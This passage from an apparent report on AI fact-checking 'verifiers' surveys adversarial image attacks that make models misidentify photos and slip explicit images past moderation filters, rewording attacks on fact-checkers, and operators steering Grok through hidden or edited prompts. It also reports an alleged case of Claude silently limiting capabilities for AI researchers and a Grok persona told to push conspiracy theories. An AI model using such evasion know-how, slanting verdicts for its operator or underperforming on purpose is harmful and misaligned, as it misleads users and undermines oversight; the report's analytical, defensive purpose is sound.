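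A test with a medicine package avoids this problem. Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of its package so that models would see a prenatal supplement, then asked whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. The GPT, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Llama models from the photograph test all called it safe in each of five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. The test used a single picture, which needed larger changes than the historical photographs did. But the answers were unambiguous false endorsements, and acting on them could cause serious harm.

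The attack also works in the other direction. Given a picture of Tylenol altered to resemble Roaccutane, Grok warned that the painkiller could severely harm a baby. Its full explanation named Roaccutane, which would alert an attentive reader, but it left the name out when asked for a single sentence. A verifier that describes what it sees before giving a verdict gives users a chance to notice the error, though many people who tag a chatbot on social media want only a quick yes or no.

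### Faces, text and filters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an adversary can make a model mistake one person for another. They altered a photograph of each of ten public figures to resemble each of the other nine, producing 90 images. Grok 4.2 named the intended wrong person for 54.4% of the images, Qwen 3.6 Plus for 48.9%, Llama 4 Maverick for 35.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 22.2%. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, so it is evidently much easier to stop a model from recognising someone than to make it mistake them for a particular other person.

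GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not part of this test because they decline to identify people in photographs. That policy did not always protect them. The researchers altered a screenshot of a *New York Times* report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, then asked who the person in the article was. GPT, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Gemini answered "Elon Musk" in every attempt, although the article's text named Ahn. Only Llama gave the right name. GPT and Claude had declined to answer the same question about an article on a drug arrest, so their refusals may have depended on how damaging the story was.

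Text in an image gives a verifier some protection. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model. To succeed, they had to alter the whole screenshot, including the words. Even then, when asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, found the full article online and named the right person. Medicine packages, which also carry prominent text, needed larger, more visible changes. A verifier might gain some of this protection by always reading the text in an image before judging the rest.

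Looking the picture up online helps less. When Zhang and colleagues gave Google's reverse image search a photograph of Donald Trump altered to resemble Musk, it returned results about Musk. An altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy produced only generic results on Google, Bing and Yandex. Taking a screenshot of the picture does not remove the changes either. A verifier that uses image search to check its initial identification may repeat the mistake, because the same changes can mislead both systems.

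The researchers tested compliance authority, an AI system's role in deciding whether content is allowed, with ten sexually explicit images. Two commercial detectors had flagged the originals with an average confidence above 98%. After the researchers altered the images to resemble toys, both detectors rated them neutral, with an average confidence above 90%. Image generators that had refused to redraw the originals accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and the toy. This attack succeeds if the filter lets the image through, so the adversary does not need to make anyone believe a statement.

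### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all the models in these tests, but later studies found the same weakness in some of the replacements. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger method on 24 models. It counted an attack as successful if the model's description of the altered picture was close enough to its description of the picture the adversary had chosen. On ten leading commercial models, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. Most of these tests allowed larger changes to the picture than Zhang and colleagues generally used. When Nie and colleagues limited the changes to the same size, average success on six of the models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%.

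The paper's most worrying result is in moderation, where altering a set of unsafe images cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. A model that misperceives an image can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, and more reasoning did not reliably help. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 64% of the time when the model answered immediately and 70% when it reasoned at length.

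An October study, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), reports even higher success rates of up to 97% across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 93% without sending the target model any questions in advance. These are best cases rather than averages. Neither study repeated the test with the historical photographs, so they do not show how often a current model would call the Apollo 11 picture fake.

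Vision remains a weak point for the newest models, even without an adversary. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models all failed on 16% of the 2,876 items in each of three runs. All eight failed on 61.8% of the counting items. GPT-6 Astra, which was added later, came first outright in 11 of 21 abilities. Recognising text, the ability that protected some images from Zhang and colleagues' attack, remained difficult, with a best score of 45.3%.

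This benchmark measures ordinary errors, and a model could improve on it without becoming harder to attack. Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020, all of which the reviewers broke.

### Rewording a claim

Anyone can reword a text claim without knowing how image models work. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates the rewording. One model rewrites a claim, and a stand-in fact-checker with web search judges the result. Other components check whether the meaning has stayed the same and decide what to try next. A rewording might use rare words, describe a person instead of naming them, or state a simple fact in a complicated sentence. Such changes make the right evidence harder to find or to match with the claim.

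The researchers began with 1,642 real claims, about half of them true. They developed the rewordings against the stand-in and then submitted them to three other checkers, including DEFAME, the open-source system that Fact2Fiction also attacked.

| Checker | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on reworded claims |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% |

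Half the claims were true and half were false, so LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than guessing after the rewording. Misspellings and look-alike characters, which earlier researchers had often used, lowered DEFAME's accuracy by about eight points at most.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, used propaganda techniques instead. They had a small language model rewrite claims from two benchmarks, FEVER and FEVEROUS, in 15 ways, such as turning them into slogans, appealing to patriotism or making them vaguer. Both benchmarks pair each claim with evidence from Wikipedia. In the main test, the researchers gave the correct evidence directly to the checkers, so any mistake had to come from how the checker compared the claim with the evidence.

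Their main checker correctly judged 94.3% of the original FEVER claims. Its accuracy fell to 76.4% on average across the 15 techniques, and to 16.4% against an attacker who could try every technique on each claim and keep the most damaging result. On FEVEROUS, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 72.6% on average and to 25.0% against that attacker. Two other checkers showed similar losses.

Replacing specific details in a claim with vague ones would also make it harder for a checker to find its own evidence. This change reduced the share of relevant Wikipedia pages that a standard keyword search found in its top five results by more than 50 percentage points. A search method based on meaning did only slightly better.

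Both studies used old models. The Sheffield team's main checker is based on a model from 2019, and its other two checkers have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ou and colleagues' stand-in ran on GPT-4o, from 2024. Current models are probably better at recognising a familiar claim when it is reworded, but neither study measures how much better.

### Endorsements, rejections and missed falsehoods

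An attack can make a checker less accurate without giving the adversary anything to publicise, so lost accuracy does not measure how useful the attack is for laundering. Among claims that their main checker had judged correctly before the attack, Leite and colleagues separately counted how often it then accepted a false claim and how often it rejected a true one. The checker had the correct evidence in every case.

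| Benchmark and attacker | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, average technique | 7.0% | 39.2% |
| FEVER, most damaging technique | 75.9% | 100% |
| FEVEROUS, average technique | 3.9% | 44.9% |
| FEVEROUS, most damaging technique | 43.4% | 99.9% |

When the checker had good evidence, an average rewording rarely led it to endorse a false claim and mostly caused it to reject true ones. Without evidence, the same checker accepted 31% to 32% of the reworded false claims, so good evidence prevented most of the false endorsements. But the evidence also made the checker reject more true claims, probably because the persuasive wording no longer matched the evidence closely.

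Those rejections help an adversary who can choose the wording of someone else's true claim, for example by paraphrasing a rival's statement and asking a chatbot about the paraphrase. They don't help someone who wants support for a falsehood. Vague wording would work much better for that purpose, since it made the checker accept 38% of false claims on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS even when it had the correct evidence.

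Keeping a verifier from detecting a falsehood also differs from getting the verifier to endorse it. If a verifier answers "not enough information", a moderation program may leave a false post online, but the person who posted it cannot present that answer as confirmation. Leite and colleagues' checkers had to choose between true and false, so some of the vague claims they accepted might have received "not enough information" from a verifier that could decline to judge. Ou and colleagues show that rewording makes checkers unreliable, but they do not separate endorsements of false claims from rejections of true ones, so their results do not show how many falsehoods checkers endorse because of rewording.

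### Whether a reworded claim still says the same thing

If rewording changes what a claim asserts, a different verdict may be correct. Leite and colleagues had a trained annotator judge a sample of rewordings against the evidence without seeing the originals. They dropped eight techniques that too often changed the correct verdict. With the remaining 15, about 90% of rewordings kept the original truth value, 8% became impossible to verify and fewer than 2% switched between true and false.

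This greatly affects the results for the strongest attacker, who can choose among 15 rewordings of every claim. If each rewording has a 90.2% chance of keeping the claim's truth value, and the chances are independent, about four claims in five will have at least one rewording with a different correct answer. An attacker who picks whichever version most confuses the checker will tend to pick those. The near-total collapse in accuracy therefore probably overstates how easily an attacker can defeat the checker with a faithful rewording.

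Keeping the truth value is also a weak test, because two entirely different claims can both be false. Leite and colleagues publish ten examples of false claims that their checker accepted after rewording. In six of them, the false detail clearly survives. For instance, one original claim was that Drake's "One Dance" was his first number one in 34 countries, when the evidence gives 15. The reworded version adds that everyone is celebrating it but keeps the wrong number, so the checker was wrong to accept it.

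Three others no longer contain the assertion that made the original false. In one, a claim that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to hatch becomes a claim that "the species" incubates its eggs for about one and a half months. The plover's eggs take about 30 days, but the new sentence doesn't name the bird and would be true of some other species. Another turns a specific statement about a Nevada politician's retirement into a slogan about handing over a baton, and an endorsement of that slogan couldn't be used to prove the original claim.

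The tenth example, a claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, was true all along, and the evidence printed beside it supports it. The benchmark had labelled the claim false, so the study counted the checker's correct answer as a successful attack. The ten examples are not a random sample, but they show the need to check a changed verdict before counting it as a false endorsement.

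While developing their rewordings, Ou and colleagues required the old and new claims to imply each other. For the final count, they required only that the two not contradict each other, and had people check the cases that failed the stricter test. Without that human check, a vaguer claim would pass easily, since "the treaty dates from the middle of the century" does not contradict "the treaty dates from 1950". One of their techniques adds conditional or speculative phrasing, which can also change what a sentence asserts, as when "the minister resigned" becomes "the minister may have resigned".

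### Correct answers to a narrower question

An adversary can also get a misleading endorsement by asking a question whose correct answer seems to confirm something else. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with the rumour that even their idealised attacker could not get a model to confirm directly. They made an image that viewers saw as a headline about the death of a famous billionaire, but that Grok interpreted as a photograph of Elon Musk. Grok rejected the story when asked about the death, because it found no other reports, but when asked who the person was, it answered "Elon Musk". Someone reading the headline, the question and the reply together would wrongly conclude that Grok had confirmed Musk's death.

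The method also works without an altered image, by pairing an ordinary photograph with an invented headline. Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) documents posts on X that use this format. One showed a made-up *New York Post* headline about a man who had rewritten Australia's rules on abortion, gay sex and marijuana, above a real photograph from an Australian newspaper. The caption asked Grok to begin with the man's religious background, apparently to set up an antisemitic insinuation. A correct answer would have appeared beneath the fake headline and could easily have seemed to authenticate it.

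People can misread an accurate result even when nobody is trying to deceive them. On 28 November 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photograph on X of a family afternoon watching American football. According to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026), OpenAI's verification tool found a SynthID watermark in the file, an invisible mark that shows the company's image tools were involved. Khanna said the next day that AI had only blurred some family photographs in the room to protect the family's privacy. Someone who saw only the watermark result could easily have concluded that the scene was fake. Khanna also posted a version with those photographs blocked out instead. OpenAI's tool found no watermark in that version, and a separate detector rated it unlikely to be AI-generated.

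If Khanna's account is right, the watermark was genuine and the tool detected it correctly. The mistake would be treating a fact about the file's history as proof that the scene was fake. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with the Apollo 11 photograph when it answered a question about the event by judging the image. An adversary could exploit this confusion by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine but embarrassing photograph and circulating the edited copy, so that any watermark check would seem to discredit the photograph. A result stating that OpenAI's tools had processed the file, but that the extent of the changes was unknown, would be just as accurate and much harder to mistake for proof of a fake.

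## Control by the people who run the verifier

The company or agency that operates a verifier can choose what it endorses without tricking it. The operator writes the model's instructions, selects its training data, decides which sources its search can return and sets rules for what it may answer. An outside adversary has to work claim by claim, planting pages on one subject or altering one picture, while a change by the operator can bias the answers to every user at once.

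### Grok's instructions in 2025

The quickest way to change a model's answers is to edit its *system prompt*, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation, because this requires no retraining. The best-documented cases involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), because Grok's replies on X are public and it has usually repeated its prompt when asked.

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Nolan describes the episode as brief but doesn't say when it began. Babuschkin argued that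 the system had worked because the open prompt let users find the problem. While the line was there, Grok could assess the remaining evidence accurately and still clear both men, because the instruction had excluded the evidence against them.

The change in May was cruder. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers, in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one that began when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI promised to prevent unreviewed changes, have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's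 prompts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

Users noticed the May change because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, they would have had much less reason to suspect anything. The known incidents are probably weighted towards clumsy changes, so we can't tell from them how common careful ones are.

In July Grok began consulting the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, apparently without anyone telling it to. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. It searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". Willison found no instruction to consult Musk and guessed that the model did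 so because it had information about who owned its maker. The Decoder reports that Grok did not consult Musk's views on trivial questions, such as which type of mango is best.

Willison published these findings on 11 July. Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation and published a new prompt line instructing Grok not to base its responses on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Grok's visible list of searches revealed this problem, but reading the prompt would not have.

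### What published prompts reveal

Publishing a prompt helps outsiders only if it is the one the model receives. Earlier that July, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed a directive from the prompt on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The company later blamed an update that was active for 16 hours, and quoted an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this instruction is not in the history of xAI's published prompts, which staff updated by hand. xAI had therefore used an instruction missing from the public copy within two months of promising to publish its prompts.

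Outsiders can also use old prompts to measure what each edit did. The *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, with the prompts xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the slant.

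### Sources, training and selective treatment

Outsiders find it harder to see how an operator has steered a model's searches or training. An audit from October 2026 suggests one way to tell the two kinds of steering apart. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race, and demanded a single name. According to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, GPT picked the Democrat in 1,082 of its 1,111 answers that chose a major-party candidate, and Grok picked the Republican in 952 of its 1,038. GPT refused to choose 313 times and Grok 375 times.

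The researchers then turned off web search for 30 races. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, while Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference came from its training and that Grok's came mainly from what it searched for and found. With search on, 39% of Grok's answers drew on a Christian conservative voter guide. A larger test without search also produced many more refusals from Grok than from GPT, but that test also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so it does not isolate the effect of turning off search.

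Neither result shows that a company intended the slant. Making a model name one candidate can also turn a slight but steady preference into a nearly unanimous one. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). The consumer apps did refuse the question, although Parikh says simple prompts got around the refusals. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of responses show detectable political bias, Miller reported for Fox News. The test result and OpenAI's estimate could both be right, since few people ask ChatGPT to choose between candidates.

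Convovo also found that a request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These might be political instructions or a technical description of the search tool. Either way, outsiders can't assume that the API gives them a model without the operator's instructions, which makes comparisons like the *Times*'s harder to repeat.

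Repeated testing can show when a model's answers change. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. But such a record can't show whether the operator changed the training, the search or the prompt.

Tests from a fresh account can also miss what particular users see. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 Americans ask election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Memory had a small effect, moving answers towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and nothing suggests that OpenAI intended it. But a verifier's operator could deliberately give some groups of users different verdicts. In June 2026 *Fortune*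 reported that Anthropic faced accusations of "secret sabotage" because Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers, though that dispute was about capabilities rather than verdicts.

Even an openly biased product can mislead people when users share its answers elsewhere. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a Grok character instructed to convince users that conspiracy theories are true. Someone who chooses that character may know what to expect, but a screenshot of its reply may not show which character wrote it.

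Governments can influence all of these choices by pressuring operators. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Researchers at Brookings warn that pressuring companies to please officials by making chatbots more conservative would undermine trust in the chatbots. Operators usually don't disclose the changes they make to comply with such laws and orders.

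### Who would judge the verifiers

Independent bodies could check whether operators' systems tell the truth, but someone could capture those bodies too. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes adjudication bodies to rule on disputed statements and certification bodies to assess whether whole systems are reliably truthful. These bodies would judge statements against the facts, not the AI's beliefs. Otherwise, an operator could train a system to believe a falsehood, and the system would pass an honesty test while repeating it.

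Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could take over the institutions that judge whether AI systems are truthful. A party might appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, whose rulings then become precedents. If the institution also relies on AI systems it previously judged truthful, its early mistakes can influence later rulings long after those judges have been replaced.

To limit this danger, they would base rulings on outside evidence rather than precedent, and let AI systems express views that the adjudicators reject, with a suitable warning. More tentatively, they suggest having several bodies so that no single group controls what counts as true, but acknowledge that this makes it more likely that someone captures at least one. Decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to capture because they rely on many scattered people who are difficult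 to identify.

Whether more bodies help depends on how many have to agree. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of capturing each body, independently of the others.

| Number of bodies | Chance of capturing at least one | Chance of capturing a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

If approval from any one body is enough, adding bodies helps the adversary. The web's certificate system has this weakness, since nearly any trusted certificate authority can vouch for any site. Requiring a majority reverses the effect, but the real benefit would be smaller than in the table, because a government that can pressure one body can often pressure others in the same country, and bodies that consult the same sources may make the same mistakes.

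Critics of *Truthful AI* think capture is likely even with good design. Control over what AI systems may say is valuable, so they expect powerful groups to obtain it. They also argue that a standard can only measure credibility, meaning that a system rarely says anything its assessors consider plainly false. Developers would then aim to satisfy the assessors, even when the assessors were wrong. Decentralisation would not solve this where nearly everyone wants to believe the same falsehood, because a decentralised body would face the same public pressure.

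The critics add that a ban on false statements could push manipulation into selective emphasis while increasing people's trust in the system. The Princeton audit traced the slant it found to what the answers emphasised, and found no substantial differences in sources or tone between personalised and ordinary answers. A test for false statements would probably miss this kind of slant.

These objections are strongest against a body that certifies truthfulness in general and weaker against narrower checks, such as whether an operator told its model to ignore certain sources. People who disagree about Musk can still agree on whether the February instruction was in Grok's prompt.

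### Telling tilt from an editorial standard

Every verifier needs rules for weighing evidence, and honest operators will choose different ones. A rule that ranks medical journals above anonymous blogs rightly changes verdicts. So if an operator's rules favour one side of a question, that alone does not show capture.

A perceived slant is also not enough to show that a verifier is biased. In a study described by Stanford GSB, more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. These ratings measure how people perceived the answers, but an accurate answer can favour one party. A verifier that endorsed equal numbers of claims from each party would be biased if one party had made more false claims.

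A better test is whether a rule selects sources for their reliability or for their conclusions. The February instruction clearly fails, because it excluded sources for criticising two named people. A July 2025 rule that Grok should assume subjective viewpoints from the media are biased is harder to judge, because it applies to every party and could be an honest editorial position.

The history of that rule is another reason for suspicion. In June Grok had answered that right-wing political violence in the United States tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In the *Times*'s tests, the May version declined to answer which side had been more violent since 2016, while the July version answered that the left had been associated with more incidents. The new answer is about incidents rather than deaths, so it doesn't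 directly contradict the June claim. An operator with an honest reason for the change could explain which measure it preferred and what evidence supported the new answer.

Musk's complaints also preceded changes on questions of opinion. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that after Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates. Either answer was reasonable, but there is reason to suspect tilt because Grok's owner had objected to the first answer and the new one matched his own views.

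Outsiders can test a verifier for unequal treatment by giving it pairs of claims that differ only in the person or party they name. Directly supplying equally strong evidence for each claim would keep differences in search results from affecting the comparison. If the verifier consistently requires more proof for claims against its owner than for claims against a rival, general caution can't explain the difference.

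Even a rule with a reasonable purpose can resemble censorship. Willison records that xAI, to stop Grok from picking up the "MechaHitler" joke in web searches, told it that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" for questions about its own identity, behaviour or preferences. Read literally, the rule would also make Grok disregard independent reports that it had given false answers. A narrower rule about its name would have solved the original problem without protecting xAI from criticism.

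Such tests can show unequal treatment but not whether anyone intended it, especially when the slant comes from training. Establishing intent would require the operator's records of who changed the model, its sources or its instructions, and why.

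## How certificate authorities were made to vouch for impostors

An operator's records can show who changed a verifier only if an intruder cannot edit them. In 2011, one or more intruders who could edit the records at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), used its servers to sign false certificates for Google, Facebook, the CIA and dozens of other names. Investigators never established the total. DigiNotar hired the security firm Fox-IT to investigate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) gave the first findings within a week, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave a fuller account a year later.

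### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration between notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for electronic signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones, and for Dutch government services such as vehicle registration. Staff needed an electronic card, a hand scan and a PIN to enter the room that held its signing servers, and a second person had to approve each request.

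The intruder instead broke in over the network on 17 June 2011, through two public web servers running outdated software. From there they moved into the office network, and on 1 July they reached the part that held the signing servers. Prins found that a single administrator login opened all of these servers, and that its password was weak enough to guess by brute force. The intruder eventually compromised all eight servers.

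DigiNotar kept its private keys in a separate device, and staff had to activate each one with a smartcard, so an intruder who controlled a server still needed an active key to sign a certificate. But some of DigiNotar's systems automatically published signed lists of revoked certificates (those withdrawn before their expiry date). The keys had to stay active to sign these lists, so the intruder could use them too.

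After a week of failed attempts, the intruder obtained the first false certificate, for Google's sites, on 10 July. By midnight the servers had signed 283 false certificates, and they signed 124 more on both 18 and 20 July. The surviving logs list 531 in total, under 53 different names.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, when staff repaired an automated daily check that compared the certificates its servers had signed with the company's office records. Over the next eight days it revoked 332 certificates and consulted an outside security firm, and by the end of July it believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed one of the Google certificates, whose serial number survived only in a deleted file.

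That certificate let an impostor site pass as Google, but the attackers still had to send people there. They probably did this by feeding false entries to the servers that translate web addresses into network addresses. Large numbers of people in Iran reached the impostor site from 4 August. Browsers checked whether the certificate was still valid through DigiNotar's status server, which returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 network addresses, before DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't check at all. The attackers could have read the victims' email and used it to reset their passwords on other services.

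The status server followed the technical standard and answered "good" for any certificate not on its revocation list, even if DigiNotar had no record of issuing it. On 1 September, DigiNotar took Fox-IT's advice and changed the server to report every unknown certificate as revoked. An AI verifier repeats the original mistake if it endorses a new rumour because it finds no evidence against it.

Outsiders exposed the attack. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user reported on a Google support forum that the Chrome browser had blocked Google's site. Google, which makes Chrome, had built in an extra check on certificates for its own sites. Most other software accepted the certificate. DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August, after the Dutch government's computer emergency team contacted the company.

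Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. The Dutch government took operational control of the company on 3 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September.

### What the logs and audits missed

Fox-IT could not establish how many false certificates existed, because the intruder had full control of the signing servers, which stored their own logs. On one server, logging stopped for six and a half hours during the night after the first false certificates were issued. On the server that handled government certificates and legally binding signatures, it stopped for eight hours on 2 July. In the interim report, Prins had written that this server's logs showed no trace of deleted entries. Both findings can be correct, because activity that was never logged leaves no entries to delete. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the absence of suspicious entries proved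 nothing.

The logs gave the name on each certificate but not its serial number, which DigiNotar needed to revoke it. Investigators recovered 333 of the 531 certificates and never found the other 198. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Some of these probably belonged to the missing certificates, but others may have come from software errors.

Investigators could identify the 531 false certificates only because the names on them were conspicuous. A false certificate for an obscure company would have looked genuine. The intruder may also have been able to create certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so nobody could safely rely on certificates that DigiNotar had apparently issued before the break-in.

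Only the certificates from the CA that served retail payments escaped suspicion, because DigiNotar said that CA's smartcard had been in a vault throughout, so its key could not have signed anything. Fox-IT pointed out that an offline record of when staff used the other smartcards might have cleared more of DigiNotar's CAs in the same way. A handwritten list would have been more useful for this than the detailed server logs, because the intruder could not have reached it.

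Audits had not exposed these weaknesses. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that an independent auditor examined DigiNotar every year against a European standard for CAs. The company displayed a favourable audit report on its website while it had weak administrator passwords, no antivirus protection and inadequate logging. The audit was itself an endorsement, and it was badly wrong. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, blames a lack of oversight, too little attention to security and having no effective plan for limiting the damage.

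DigiNotar also knew about false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives this as the first reason for permanently removing the company from its list of trusted CAs. Mozilla also cited the unknown number of false certificates and the evidence that attackers were already using them.

DigiNotar may have thought silence was safer, since a CA that admits to signing false certificates risks losing the trust its business depends on. But Comodo, another CA, had disclosed a similar attack four months earlier and stayed in business.

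### Break-ins, delegates and governments

Comodo allowed partner companies to request certificates through accounts on its systems. On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into one of these partners and used its account to obtain nine false certificates within two hours, for sites including Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla. According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), Comodo discovered the attack almost immediately through an internal check and revoked the certificates. Fox-IT later found the same signature, a phrase in Persian, in the traces of this intrusion and the one at DigiNotar.

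Mozilla continued to trust Comodo, explaining that the company had contained the problem and reported it at once. Comodo's size may also have protected it. ENISA observed that the company had about a quarter of the world market, and that removing such a large CA would have had serious consequences for the web.

AI verifiers also depend on delegates, such as another company's search index that a chatbot may use for evidence. An attacker who broke into that company could influence the chatbot's verdicts without touching the chatbot. Cleaning up would be harder than it was for Comodo, which could trace nine certificates to one partner's account. An index contributes to millions of answers, mixed with other evidence, so the operator could not easily tell which verdicts depended on the false entries.

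The closest AI counterpart to the DigiNotar break-in is unauthorised access to a verifier's instructions, which xAI blamed for Grok's fixation on South Africa in May 2025. An attacker needs a CA's private key to forge its signature, but anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, which usually has no signature. Attackers therefore have much less need to break into a chatbot's operator, and doing so is worth the effort mainly if they want the false verdict to reach people who ask the chatbot themselves.

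Governments can also put pressure on the certificate system. In the DigiNotar case, the documented pressure concerned whether to keep trusting certificates, not whether to sign false ones. The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates DigiNotar issued for government services, because its experts believed the intruder had not reached them, and Mozilla agreed. After auditing DigiNotar, the government withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption within the same week. The government may have been sincere, but it was vouching for a system its own services depended on.

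A more serious fear is that a government will spy on people by ordering a CA to sign a false certificate. The DigiNotar case shows how much a false certificate could achieve, but it is not an example of such an order. The traces pointed to an intruder in Iran, and Fox-IT's public reports do not establish whether any government was involved.

A government that wants to influence AI verifiers can do so openly, through rules such as China's. The effects would be harder to prove than a false certificate, which is a signed file that a victim can keep as evidence, as the Gmail user's forum post showed. Pressure to be cautious about a subject may change many answers slightly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the result from ordinary editorial policy.

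### Malware with Apple's approval

Apple's notarisation service resembles an AI verifier more closely than a certificate authority does, because it judges content rather than identity. Developers submit Mac software to Apple, which scans it for malicious code, and recent versions of macOS block programs that lack Apple's approval. In August 2020 Objective-See, a site about Mac security, reported that Apple had approved several copies of Shlayer, then the most common malware on Macs. A website with an address very similar to that of Homebrew, a popular developer tool, offered them as an Adobe Flash Player update.

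Apple revoked the approvals on 28 August. Two days later the same website was distributing nearly identical malware with a new approval under another developer's name. Revocation had stopped the copies that Objective-See reported, but malware could still fool the scan. Malwarebytes' *Apple’s notarization process fails to protect* says that hardly anyone outside Apple understands how notarisation works, so outsiders could not tell what the scan had missed or whether Apple had fixed it.

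Attackers have also found ways to keep malicious code out of the scan. Jamf's *From ClickFix to code signed* describes a program that carried Apple's approval in late 2025 and downloaded a malicious script only after a user opened it, so Apple had not seen the script when it approved the program.

Both methods would work against AI verifiers. An adversary can submit altered versions of an image to a detector until one passes, or wait for a chatbot to endorse a web page and then change the page. But when Apple discovers that it approved a program by mistake, it can revoke the approval, and a Mac can check for that before running the program. There is no similar check for a screenshot of a chatbot's verdict.

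### The hijacked route behind the KLAYswap theft

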